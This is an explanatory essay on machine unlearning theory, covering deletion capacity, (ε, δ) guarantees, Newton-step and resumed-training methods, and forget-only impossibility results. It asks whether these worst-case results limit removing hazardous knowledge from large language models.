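# Does Worst-Case Unlearning Theory Apply to Removing Knowledge from Large Language Models?

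## What deletion theory measures and what knowledge removal asks for

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most early work addressed a legal need. European data protection law gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data, and a model trained on personal data can leak parts of it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms derived from that data. Retraining on the remaining data satisfies any such request, but for a large model it can take weeks and cost millions, so researchers looked for cheaper procedures and for proofs that they work.

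Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since also used "unlearning" to mean removing knowledge from a model. These models are trained on trillions of words of text, some of which contains information that developers would rather the model did not have, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Whether theorems about deleting data apply to removing knowledge depends on what the theorems assume and measure.

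### Training and convexity

A language model is a function that predicts the next word of a text using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function f(w, z) measures how badly the model with parameters w predicts the training example z. The training algorithm adjusts w step by step to lower the training loss, which is the average of f(w, z) over all n training examples. The test loss, F(w), is the average over new examples from the same source, and it matters more to the model's users.

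A loss is convex if averaging two parameter settings never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses, that is, if f(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ t·f(a) + (1 − t)·f(b) for all settings a and b and every t between 0 and 1. Several settings may tie for the lowest loss, but there are no higher local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. Deletion theorists rely heavily on convexity because, under some further conditions on the curvature, removing a few examples from the average loss moves its lowest point only a short way, and a formula can predict roughly where it goes.

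Neural networks lack this property, as a small example shows. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner et al., 2021) gives a network with two hidden neurons that fits two data points perfectly. Swapping the two neurons, along with the weights attached to them, leaves the network's function unchanged, so its loss is still zero. The output weights are 1 and −1 in one version and −1 and 1 in the other, so they cancel when the two versions are averaged. The averaged network returns zero for every input, and its loss is 1/2, whereas a convex loss would have stayed at zero.

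A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has many freedoms of the same kind. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged, including reorderings of neurons and of attention heads (the parallel units through which a transformer relates words to one another). If the loss were convex, one could average a trained transformer over every reordering of its neurons without increasing the loss. But all the neurons in any layer of the averaged network would be identical, so a layer with thousands of neurons could do no more than a layer with one.

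The effect is large in real models. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) studied two separately trained versions of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter language model. Each version had a perplexity of about 13 on a standard set of Wikipedia text, which means it was roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely words. The model halfway between them had a perplexity of 558. Much of that gap comes from the relabelling problem, since the halfway model's perplexity fell to 15.7 after Li and Shen lined up the internal parts of the two models. But lining them up does not make the loss convex in the weights that an unlearning algorithm has to work on.

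Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds finish with different weights, so unlearning no longer has a single target model. Any comparison with retraining therefore has to compare distributions of models.

### The (ε, δ) guarantee and deletion capacity

The full training set S has n examples. The examples submitted for removal form the forget set U, and the remaining data, S∖U, is the retain set. The reference model is the one that retraining from scratch on the retain set would produce.

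Exact unlearning means that the unlearned model has the same distribution as the reference model. Most theorists settle for nearly the same distribution, and they borrow their measure of closeness from differential privacy, a technique for hiding any one person's contribution to a computation. In the version by Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, a training algorithm A and an unlearning algorithm Ā achieve (ε, δ)-unlearning if

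Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ W] + δ

and if the inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged. This must be true for every training set S of size n, every forget set U of at most m examples, and every collection W of possible models. T(S) is side information, meaning anything stored about the training data, besides the model, to help with later deletions. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty deletion request, so the probability on the right describes a model that never trained on U and then went through the unlearning step with nothing to remove.

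Suppose the reference procedure produces a particular kind of model 10 per cent of the time. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, unlearning must produce that kind of model between 3.7 and 27 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.1, the range narrows to between 9 and 11 per cent. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce identical distributions of models and the deletion is exact.

A model can be close to a retrained one and still get the deleted examples right. If the reference model would get them right because it learned the same pattern from other data, the unlearned model should too. Closeness also does not ensure that a model is useful. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) points out that an algorithm that returns the same model whatever its input would satisfy the guarantee perfectly.

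For that reason Sekhari and colleagues attach an accuracy condition. The deletion capacity of a pair of algorithms that achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning is the largest m for which

E[ max F(Ā(U, A(S), T(S))) − F* ] ≤ 0.01,

where the maximum runs over all forget sets U of at most m examples and F* is the lowest test loss that any parameter setting could reach. In words, it is the largest number of examples that the algorithms can delete, under the guarantee, while the test loss stays within 0.01 of the best possible. The figure 0.01 is a convention, and Sekhari and colleagues note that any small constant would do. Ordinary learning error counts against the allowance as well, since F* is the best possible loss and not the loss of the model before deletion. For convex losses, the capacity that they can guarantee is a share of the dataset that shrinks as the number of parameters grows.

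### A mean and a set of coin flips

The simplest problem that Sekhari and colleagues analyse has a single parameter. The data are n numbers, the loss is f(w, z) = (w − z)², and the setting that minimises the training loss is the plain average, w₁. The learner stores w₁ and throws the numbers away. When a request arrives to delete m of them, the requester supplies those m numbers, and the unlearning algorithm subtracts them and rescales:

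w₂ = n/(n − m) · (w₁ − (1/n) · sum of the deleted numbers).

The result is the average of the remaining numbers. Retraining would have given the same value, so the deletion is exact (ε = δ = 0). It needed neither the retain set nor any noise.

Now suppose the data are 1,000 flips of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and exactly half are heads. The average is 0.5, which is also the best possible estimate. If somebody then deletes 50 flips, all of them heads, the average of the rest is 450/950, or about 0.474. Sekhari and colleagues describe the shift as about m/n; for a half-and-half sample it is m/(2(n − m)), or about 0.026 here. The deletion is still perfect, but the retain set no longer represents the coin, so retraining from scratch would give the same wrong estimate.

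The same arithmetic gives the deletion capacity. For a fair coin, the test loss exceeds its minimum by the square of the error in the estimate, so an allowance of 0.01 permits an error of 0.1. Deleting only heads produces that error once about a sixth of all the flips are gone. Past that point, the method still deletes perfectly but no longer meets the accuracy condition. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some losses, every method has a deletion limit proportional to n, including more refined algorithms and those that keep the whole retain set.

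### Three senses of "worst case"

If the 50 deleted flips had been chosen at random, the average would typically have moved by about 0.004, roughly a seventh as far. Deletion capacity ignores this milder case because its definition takes a maximum over forget sets, which means assuming that an opponent sees the data and picks the most damaging one. Real requests can resemble this worst case, since people who ask a hospital to erase their records may well have a diagnosis in common, and their deletions would then all shift the result in the same direction. But a guarantee against the worst possible request can be far more pessimistic than what a developer sees when requests arrive more or less at random.

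The guarantee also has to hold for every dataset, including datasets that nobody would collect. Radić and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a learner that takes labelled points on a line and returns the leftmost positive one. The model is 3 whether the positive points are 3, 4 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9, but after the point 3 is deleted, the reference model is 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. A forget-only method has access only to the trained model and the forget set. These are identical in both cases, so the method must give the same answer and be wrong in at least one of them. The learner discarded the information that deletion later needed. A developer has only one training set to worry about, but a forget-only method cannot exploit this because it has no access to that set. The accuracy half of deletion capacity is less strict, since it averages over datasets drawn at random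 from one source.

The standard definition is also pessimistic about what an observer knows. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) argue that it implicitly assumes an observer who holds the entire retain set and can rerun the algorithm on it. Their example is a system that trains on a small random sample of its data and discards the rest. After a deletion request, it retrains on what is left of the sample. An observer who sees the new model and the stored sample learns nothing about the deleted points. Yet the procedure violates the standard definition, because real retraining would have drawn a new full-size sample. Lu and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee against an observer who sees only what the system has stored. It is equivalent to the standard one if the system stores everything. For linear classification, it allows exact deletion without keeping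 the full dataset, which is impossible under the standard definition.

These three choices are independent, so a theorem can cover worst-case requests but only weak observers. A certified method, meaning one with a proved guarantee of this kind, is only as relevant as the combination of choices its guarantee was proved for.

### Fifty records or a dangerous subject

A hospital has trained a model on 100,000 patient records, and 50 patients ask it to delete theirs. This is example deletion, which means removing the influence of specified training examples, with the reference model as the standard of success. The forget set is clearly defined because it is a list of 50 records. If the new model still predicts those patients' illnesses accurately because the other 99,950 records show the same patterns, the deletion has not failed.

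A developer may instead want a language model to lose the knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The developer has no list of the documents that teach it. The relevant facts appear in different words in textbooks, review articles, theses, the methods sections of papers and web forums, and many of those documents are mostly about something harmless. Concept removal means removing everything a model learned about a topic, whichever documents taught it. The developer can collect some hazardous documents and use them as a forget set, but the full concept set, every training document that teaches the concept, is usually much larger and nobody knows its boundaries. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed to the knowledge. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning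 in 2024*, gives the example of the fact that Joe Biden was president, which appeared in news reports, books, casual messages and Liu's own blog post. Deleting any handful of those texts would leave the fact in place.

In the coin-flip example, deleting 50 heads out of 500 is a perfect deletion of those examples and slightly lowers the estimated probability of heads, but no one would say it removes the model's knowledge that the coin can land heads. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for the two goals, "untraining" for example deletion and "unlearning" for concept removal. They are the same only if the forget set contains every training example of the concept.

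Removing knowledge also requires someone to decide where a concept ends. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) uses the example of bomb-making, where a model could lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the general chemistry behind them. That is a policy choice, which training records can't settle. Yoon and colleagues would keep the term "machine unlearning" for deletions with a precisely specified forget set. They describe WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as a measure of suppressed capability, because it checks whether a model's answers get worse and does not compare the model with a retrained one.

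A patient with a legal right to erasure may want proof of deletion, but Liu suggests that a developer correcting a model can be more lenient, since people already deploy models they judge safe enough without any formal guarantee. That seems right for minor faults but less so for knowledge about pathogens, where one determined user who recovers it could be enough to do the harm.

There are three positions on whether theorems about deleting named examples apply to removing a body of knowledge from a language model. The first is that they set real limits, because several common unlearning methods for language models use little more than the trained model and a forget set, and Radić and colleagues prove that no method confined to those two inputs can succeed in every case. The second is that the theorems are correct but do not cover concept removal, because the distinctions drawn by Triantafillou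 and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues place it outside the definition on which the theorems rest. The third is that theorists must rebuild the guarantees around concepts. Allouah and colleagues (2025) begin to do this in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* by looking for edited training data that is statistically far from the material to forget and close to the material to keep.

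## The deletion-capacity bounds, with numbers at the scale of a language model

Some of the theorems describe an algorithm and show that it can delete at least a certain number of examples. A developer can rely on that number only if the model meets the theorem's assumptions. Other theorems are impossibility results, which limit how many examples any algorithm in a given class can delete. They apply only if that class includes the developer's method.

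The results here are for convex losses, and the sharpest need strong convexity. A loss is λ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, so the training loss has a single lowest point. Theorists usually also assume that the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that the loss on any one example changes by at most L for each unit of distance that the parameters move. This limits how much a single example can affect the model. Sekhari and colleagues use these two assumptions to show that deleting m of n examples moves the lowest point of the training loss by at most 2mL/(λn). Most of the later results depend on this inequality. If L and λ are both 1, deleting one example in a thousand moves that point by at most 0.002. Below, d is the number of parameters and α is the error limit, which was 0.01 in the definition of deletion capacity.

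### A limit on every method

The broadest impossibility result applies to every unlearning method. Sekhari and colleagues prove that, for ε = 1 and δ of at most 0.005, there is a strongly convex loss and a data source for which no method's deletion capacity exceeds cn, where c is a constant below 1.

Their proof uses two data sources that an opponent can make indistinguishable by deleting examples. In round numbers, suppose that one source yields numbers spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and the other between 0.45 and 0.95. The learner has to estimate the source's average, which is 0.5 or 0.7. The opponent deletes every number below 0.45 if the data come from the lower source, and every number above 0.75 if they come from the higher one. Either way, this removes about 40 per cent of the data and leaves the rest spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.75. The reference models are therefore the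 same for both sources, and a method that imitates them exactly must give the same answer for both. The best compromise is 0.6, which is wrong by 0.1 in either case and so has an excess loss of 0.01, which is all that the definition allows.

An unlearning algorithm that still has the full dataset could identify the source of the data, but using that information would make its output differ from the reference model. Retraining from scratch also reaches the error limit at about 40 per cent, so no exact method can do better than retraining in this example.

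### Adding noise before anyone asks

Differential privacy can make it possible to fulfill a deletion request without changing the model. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one record in its dataset changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Some algorithms extend this protection to any group of m records. A model trained this way on the full dataset is already nearly indistinguishable from one trained without those m records, so the unlearning step can return it unchanged.

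The algorithm adds noise during training, which makes the model less accurate. To protect a group of m records at level ε, it must protect each record at roughly ε/m, which takes about m times as much noise. The noise goes into every parameter. A random vector with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates has a length of about σ√d, so the disturbance to the model grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The resulting error is of order m√d/(εn), so the method can delete on the order of εn/√d examples.

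Sekhari and colleagues showed that this much is achievable, up to logarithmic factors. Their impossibility result was much weaker: a method that ignores the forget set cannot delete even one example if n is below about √d/ε. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) closed the gap by proving that, up to a constant factor, the capacity is εnα/√(d log(1/δ)) for convex losses and εn√α/√(d log(1/δ)) for strongly convex ones.

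The impossibility proof starts from a known limit on how accurately a private algorithm can compute averages in d dimensions, and extends it from individuals to groups by copying records. If an algorithm protects groups of m among n records, we can run it on a dataset made of m copies each of n/m records. Changing one original record changes m copies, which the group guarantee covers. So protecting groups of m among n records is at least as hard as protecting single records in a dataset m times smaller.

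Huang and Canonne state the limit for every method without side information, but their proof covers only differentially private algorithms, which ignore the forget set. The running average from the coin-flip example stores only the model and the count n, yet it deletes exactly in any number of dimensions because it subtracts the deleted values. The n/√d limit is therefore safe to apply to methods that protect the data in advance and then leave the model alone, but not to every forget-only method. The popular unlearning methods for language models use the forget set, so the limit may not hold for them.

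### Correcting the model with a Newton step

Sekhari and colleagues achieve a higher deletion capacity by using the forget set and a modest amount of side information. Their algorithm estimates the model that retraining would have produced, then adds enough noise to hide the error in the estimate.

Training ends at ŵ, the lowest point of the training loss, where the slopes from all n examples sum to zero. The average slope over the retain set at ŵ is therefore −1/(n − m) times the sum of the slopes from the m examples in the forget set, so the algorithm can compute it without seeing the retain set.

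It also needs to know how far to move, which depends on the curvature. The Hessian of a loss is a d × d table of second derivatives, which record how the slope in each direction changes as each parameter moves. The learner computes the Hessian of the training loss at ŵ and stores it. When a request arrives, the unlearning algorithm subtracts the forget set's share, which leaves the Hessian Ĥ of the loss on the retain set, and computes

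w̄ = ŵ + 1/(n − m) · Ĥ⁻¹ · (sum of the slopes ∇f(ŵ, z) over the forget set).

This is one step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss as a quadratic and moves to its minimum. The loss in the coin-flip problem is quadratic, so the step gives exactly the same average as retraining. The original average is 0.5, the loss on each of the 50 deleted heads has a slope of −1 there, and the Hessian is 2, so the new average is 0.5 − 50/(950 × 2), or about 0.474.

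With other losses, the curvature changes along the way, so the jump doesn't land exactly on the retrained model. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most M, w̄ lies within 2ML²m²/(λ³n²) of the retrained model. This bound is proportional to m²/n² because the error of a quadratic approximation grows with the square of the distance travelled, and that distance is proportional to m/n.

The algorithm then adds Gaussian noise to every parameter. The noise's standard deviation is the bound on the distance between the unlearned and reference models before the noise, multiplied by √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) and divided by ε. The noise makes the two models hard to tell apart, because the centres of their distributions are closer together than either distribution is wide.

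The gain over differential privacy comes from having a smaller distance to hide with noise. If the request covers one example in a thousand, a private training algorithm must hide a shift of order 10^−3, while the Newton step leaves only about 10^−6 to hide. Over d parameters the total noise is of order √d · m²/(εn²), so m can reach about n√ε/d^(1/4), again up to logarithms, before the noise exceeds a fixed limit. For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, Sekhari and colleagues make it strongly convex by adding a small penalty on the size of the parameters, and obtain a capacity with the same dependence on n and d.

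This result shows what one algorithm can achieve, and they left open whether any dependence on d was necessary. The algorithm's memory use does not grow with the dataset, but it must store a Hessian with d² entries. The unlearning time grows with md², plus the time to invert the matrix. They expected the method to beat retraining when examples far outnumber parameters, but large language models can have more parameters than training documents.

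### Resuming training on the retain set

The dependence on d disappears if the developer keeps the data. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan et al., 2024) analyses a simple procedure. The learner trains until the model is close to the minimum of the loss. After a deletion request, it resumes training from that model on the retain set alone until the model is close to the new minimum, then adds a little Gaussian noise.

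The procedure works because the loss on the retain set has a unique global minimum. The reference run, trained without the forget set, ends up near the same point, and longer training can bring the two runs arbitrarily close together. Little noise is then needed to mask the remaining difference, so Allouah and colleagues can set the total size of the noise as a fixed share of the error limit, whatever d is. A larger model needs more precise training, but for strongly convex losses the extra work grows only with the logarithm of d, because each step of gradient descent shrinks the remaining distance to the minimum by a constant factor.

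The resulting capacity is of order n√α, a constant fraction of the dataset. Earlier results in robust statistics on estimating an average when an opponent tampers with part of the data show that no method can improve on that order in general. This answered the question Sekhari and colleagues had left open.

An early version of the proof wrongly treated the slope of the test loss as zero at the point where the training loss is lowest, but the two losses have different lowest points. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy identified the mistake and gave a corrected bound in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026). Allouah and colleagues have since fixed their proof, and the n√α capacity still holds.

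The main condition is that the minimum is unique. Some non-convex problems meet this condition, but a transformer does not because its neurons are interchangeable. The method also needs the whole retain set at deletion time, so it is close to retraining from a better starting point. Its deletion capacity is large because it drops the goal of deleting without the data.

### Forget data from somewhere else

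The n√α result is for in-distribution forget data, meaning the whole training set came from the same source as the test data and the opponent then chose which examples to delete. The choice can be as lopsided as 50 heads out of 50. Forget data are out-of-distribution if up to m of the training examples may come from anywhere, while the retain set and the test data share a source.

One out-of-distribution example can make the method slower than retraining, which defeats its purpose. Suppose a model is the average of 999 numbers near 0.5 and one number equal to a million. The average is about 1,000. When someone deletes the outlier, resumed training starts about 1,000 units from the right answer, while retraining from zero starts half a unit away. Allouah and colleagues prove that for a simple strongly convex loss and any retain set, a single example can push the starting point arbitrarily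 far from the right answer. The method still reaches the right model eventually, but attackers could slow it down by planting such examples and then requesting their deletion.

Their repair changes the original training. At every step, for each parameter, the learner discards the m largest and m smallest slopes across all the examples and averages the rest. This trimmed mean limits the influence of outliers, so resumed training starts near the right answer whatever the forget set contains. The method can delete a constant fraction of the data, which is at most a third and is smaller for losses whose curvature varies a lot between directions. Allouah and colleagues ran a test on linear regression with 1,000 synthetic examples, shifting the labels of 1, 100 or 450 of them. Unlearning could be ten times slower after ordinary training than after trimmed training.

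A developer would have to choose trimmed training before knowing what anyone will want deleted. Trimming could also remove harmless knowledge from a language model. A document that teaches something rare probably produces unusual slopes, so trimming would tend to discard rare knowledge whether or not it is harmful.

The choice of test data has a larger effect when the target is a hazardous topic. Under the in-distribution definition, the test data include the topic, so removing it successfully lowers the model's score and uses up part of the error allowance. The out-of-distribution definition measures accuracy only on data from the source of the retain set, which is closer to what the developer wants. By that measure, Allouah and colleagues find almost no accuracy limit on resumed training, which can delete nearly all data from outside the source as long as enough of the retain set is left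 to learn from. The remaining constraint is computing time. The fixed-fraction limit therefore depends partly on expecting the model to still perform well on the kind of data that was deleted. It would matter less for a topic that the developer could separate cleanly from the rest of the corpus.

### The best that any method can do

Until 2026 nobody had established how close these algorithms came to the best possible. Regehr and colleagues settled most of the question for losses that are strongly convex and smooth, meaning that their curvature also has an upper limit. The smallest excess test loss that any method can guarantee after m worst-case deletions is of order

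1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The 1/n term is the ordinary error of learning from a finite sample, and the rest is the extra error from deletion. The upper and lower bounds match this formula up to a factor that depends on the ratio between the loss's largest and smallest curvature. For estimating an average, the two bounds match up to constants. The lower bound covers every (ε, δ)-unlearning method with δ of at most 1/5, including those that store all the data.

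Retraining from scratch adds (m/n)² to the error, and a better method could improve on this only through the exponential factor. With ten billion parameters and ε = 1, that factor is smaller than 1 by about two parts in ten billion. Halving the added error would take an ε of about 3.5 billion. Even at ε = 10, the guarantee lets the probability of an outcome differ by a factor of 22,000 between the unlearned model and the reference model. At any ε small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful, retraining is almost exactly as accurate as deletion can be in a large model.

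The impossibility proof extends the two-source argument to many data sources. Each source produces mostly zeros and a small share of copies of one vector, which points in a different direction for each source. The opponent deletes every copy, leaving only zeros whatever the source was. Under the guarantee, the unlearned models for all these sources must then resemble a single reference model, but they must differ to be accurate. The number of well-separated directions grows exponentially with d, so ε has to be comparable to d before the guarantee becomes loose enough to help.

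A method can be more accurate than retraining because the deleted examples came from the same source as the test data, and retraining discards the information they carried about it. The algorithm that Regehr and colleagues construct for very large ε keeps that information by usually returning a point close to the original model after a deletion request. The reference procedure usually returns a point close to the retrained model, but occasionally picks one at random from a region wide enough to contain every original model that the request could have started from. It therefore has a small chance of also returning a point near the original model, which is enough to satisfy the definition when ε is so large. The algorithm is accurate because it deletes almost nothing, so it would be no use to a developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge.

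Regehr and colleagues also found a loophole in the usual accuracy condition, which measures the error of the unlearned model but ignores that of the reference model. Under that condition, the best algorithm uses the size of its dataset to detect whether anyone has deleted data, and makes the reference model noisier so that it is easier to imitate. They consider this contrary to the spirit of unlearning and require both models to be accurate. This requirement hardly affects the rate; it replaces d with d + 2 in the exponent.

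Their paper also improves the older results. Sekhari and colleagues had used a bound on excess loss that grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum, but near the minimum of a smooth convex loss, the excess grows only with the square of that distance. With the tighter bound, the error due to the Newton step's noise falls from order √d · m²/(εn²) to the square of that quantity, which raises the deletion capacity.

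### A billion documents and ten billion parameters

Suppose a developer trained a model with ten billion parameters (d = 10^10) on a billion documents (n = 10^9). The error limit α is 0.01 and ε is 1. The loss is strongly convex, and L, λ, M and the other constants all equal 1. The figures leave out logarithmic factors and illustrate the formulas. They are not meant as predictions for a transformer, whose loss is not convex.

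| Method | What it uses besides the model | Capacity formula | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training, no later change (Huang and Canonne) | Nothing | εn√α/√d | 1,000 |
| Newton step (Sekhari and colleagues) | Forget set and stored Hessian | n√(εα)/d^(1/4) | About 3 × 10^5 |
| Resumed training (Allouah and colleagues) | Forget set and full training data | n√α | 10^8 |

The last column uses √α = 0.1, √d = 100,000 and d^(1/4) ≈ 316. Including the logarithms would lower the two smaller figures. With δ = 10^−9, the private method's figure would fall by a factor of between four and five, and the Newton step's by a factor of about two. The sharper analysis by Regehr and colleagues raises the Newton step's capacity to about a million documents. Requiring δ = 0 has a much larger effect than the logarithms. By Regehr and colleagues' formulas, the Newton step could then delete about 3,000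 documents and the private method none. Retraining is exact, so its capacity would not change.

Suppose that a hazardous topic fills 1 per cent of the corpus, or ten million documents, and that these documents could be counted. That is 10,000 times the capacity of private training and about 30 times that of the Newton step, or ten times on the sharper analysis. It is a tenth of the capacity of resumed training. On these numbers, the two certified methods that work without the training data fall well short. Resumed training has enough capacity, but it needs all of the retain set.

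The Newton step would be impractical even for a small request. Its Hessian would have 10^20 entries and take up 400 exabytes at four bytes each, compared with 40 gigabytes for the model itself. Sekhari and colleagues also work out when retraining is quicker than their method. With the constants set to 1, one sufficient condition is that m^5 · d² exceeds n²ε. For a single document, the left side is 10^20 and the right side is 10^18, so retraining would be quicker from the first deletion.

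Resumed training saves much more computation on small deletion requests than on large ones. According to the bounds by Allouah and colleagues, the number of passes over the data grows with the logarithm of the starting point's distance from the answer, relative to the precision that the guarantee requires. If training from scratch starts one unit from the answer, it needs about 28 passes on this scale. Deleting a thousand documents needs about 0.7 passes, roughly a fortieth as many. Deleting the ten million documents of the hazardous topic needs about 18, roughly two-thirds as many as training from scratch.

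These comparisons are sensitive to the constants, especially the curvature λ. If λ is 0.01 and the other constants stay at 1, the capacity of the Newton step falls from about 300,000 documents to about 300, because its noise grows with 1/λ³. The guaranteed capacity of resumed training falls from 10^8 documents to about 10^6, a tenth of the hazardous topic. So whether the topic fits within that limit depends on the value the example assumes for λ.

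The impossibility results are loose in the other direction. With its constants written out, the proof by Regehr and colleagues sets a maximum larger than the dataset at an error limit of 0.01, so it rules out no deletion request. The small examples give a better idea of the limit, which is about a sixth of the data for the fair coin and 40 per cent for the evenly spread numbers. A transformer's loss curves downwards in some directions, so there is no positive λ to put into any of these formulas.

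## The case that the theory sets real limits

Even without a capacity figure for transformers, the theorems could limit what developers of language models can do. An impossibility theorem can rule out a general guarantee with a single hard case, and some of these theorems do not assume convexity.

### Limits inherited from convex problems

An impossibility result for convex losses also applies to every larger class of losses that contains them, because a method that works for the whole class must work for the convex ones. Guarantees do not extend this way, since one that holds for convex losses may fail for others. For example, a company that certifies an unlearning method for any model a customer might train cannot promise more than is possible for linear regression, because a customer could train a linear regression.

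The hard cases are ordinary problems. Huang and Canonne use a linear loss for their convex result, and Regehr and colleagues start from estimating an average. Convex problems also turn up inside language models. Developers often freeze a trained model and fit only a new linear classifier on top of it, as Lu and colleagues point out. Fitting that classifier with the usual loss functions is a convex problem, so the convex theorems apply directly to deletions from it.

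But a result of this kind shows only that a hard case exists, not that it resembles a particular transformer trained on a particular corpus. No lossless compression program can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, yet compression programs routinely shorten English text. Similarly, a developer could use an unlearning method that works on its own language models even if it fails on some linear regression.

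The inherited limits are also loose. In the coin example, a method that imitates retraining can delete about a sixth of the flips before it breaks the accuracy condition, far more than the 1 per cent of a corpus that a hazardous topic might fill. The much tighter limit of order n/√d applies to methods that leave the model unchanged after a deletion request, and such methods cannot remove hazardous knowledge. The inherited limits do not rule out every guarantee for non-convex losses either. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) gives a certified method for such losses, but its general performance guarantee concerns the average steepness of the loss along the training path, whereas the convex limits restrict the test loss.

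The inheritance argument rules out a universal guarantee of accurate deletion. To apply it to a given transformer, someone would have to show that the model's own training problem contains one of the hard cases.

### Two datasets behind one model

The argument by Radić and colleagues does not require convexity. The obstacle they study is missing information, as in the example of the leftmost positive point. It arises whenever two datasets produce the same trained model but have clearly different reference models after the same deletion.

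A learner that returns the median of its data has the same problem. The datasets −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 both have a median of 0, but deleting two zeros changes the median to −10 in the first and 10 in the second.

A forget-only method could hedge by answering −10 half the time and 10 the other half. Suppose the reference procedure adds a little noise and lands near the right median 99 per cent of the time. No single answer is near both −10 and 10, so the forget-only method misses at least half the time on at least one of the datasets, while the reference procedure misses 1 per cent of the time. The ratio is at least 50, so if δ is zero, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9.

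The bound grows with the number of datasets that share a model. If a thousand datasets shared one and each needed a different answer, the method would give at least one of those answers no more than 0.1 per cent of the time, while the reference procedure would give it 99 per cent of the time. The probabilities differ by a factor of at least 990, so ε is at least 6.9. Radić and colleagues state their theorem for a related measure of closeness, the Rényi divergence, but the reasoning is the same.

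For some learners no finite ε is possible. A hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and only the points nearest the boundary affect where it goes. Radić and colleagues construct two datasets with the same boundary and one point in common. Deleting that point rotates the correct boundary 45 degrees one way for the first dataset and 45 degrees the other way for the second. The weights that describe the boundary can also be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how far apart the two reference models can be, and no fixed amount of noise is enough to hide the difference.

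Radić and colleagues prove that collisions like these exist for any learner that minimises its number of training errors, as long as a limited number of labelled examples is enough to single out each classifier it could return. Their construction combines a few examples that fit one classifier with a larger group that fits another. The larger group outweighs the smaller one, so the smaller group has no effect on the trained model until the larger group is deleted.

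A neural network with finite-precision parameters can represent only finitely many classifiers, so it meets the condition in principle. But the construction might need far more examples than any corpus contains, and gradient descent does not exactly minimise training errors. Two different corpora are also unlikely to produce exactly the same ten billion parameters. A second version of the theorem covers datasets that lead to nearly the same distribution of models. This suits randomly initialised networks better, but the bound weakens as the distributions move apart. Nobody has shown that two realistic corpora produce similar enough distributions of transformers for the bound to matter.

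### Ten bits to learn, a thousand to delete

A model could avoid these failures by storing more about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much more, using the learner that returns the leftmost positive point on a line.

Suppose the line has a million positions (N = 10^6), the dataset has a thousand points (n = 10^3), and each request deletes 100 of them (m = 100). Divide the line into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 positions, and put one data point at a random position in each block. The first 99 points are negative and the rest are positive. The learner returns the position of the 100th point, which is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 positions in its block, so identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. In general, ordinary learning stores log(N/n) bits about the dataset.

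Now consider 100 possible deletion requests. The first deletes the 99 negative points and the first positive point, so the right answer becomes the second positive point. The second deletes 98 negative points and the first two positive points, so the right answer becomes the third positive point. Each later request deletes one fewer negative point and one more positive point, until the last deletes the first 100 positive points and no negative ones.

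None of these requests includes the point that becomes the new answer. A forget-only method can get that point only from the model, and any of the 100 requests might arrive, so the model must contain the positions of 100 further points. At about 10 bits each, these positions take roughly 1,000 bits, or m·log(N/n). A method that may return the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time still needs about 920. Recording the whole dataset would take about 10,000 bits, so the model must hold about a tenth as much information as the full dataset. This fraction rises to half when m is 500, the largest request this result covers.

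No unlearning method can solve this problem while the model remains a single threshold, because a threshold with a million possible values can hold only 20 bits of information. The learner would have to return something larger.

Strong convexity does not help either. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, has a strongly convex loss. Suppose the model has one coefficient for each category of example, and one category contains equally many examples labelled +1 and −1. Its coefficient is 0 whether there is one example of each label or three. With a penalty of 1, deleting one +1 example changes the correct coefficient to −1/2 in the first case and −1/6 in the second. The trained coefficient is the same in both cases, so a forget-only method cannot determine which answer is correct. The Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues gets the right answer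 because the Hessian it stores contains the number of examples in each category.

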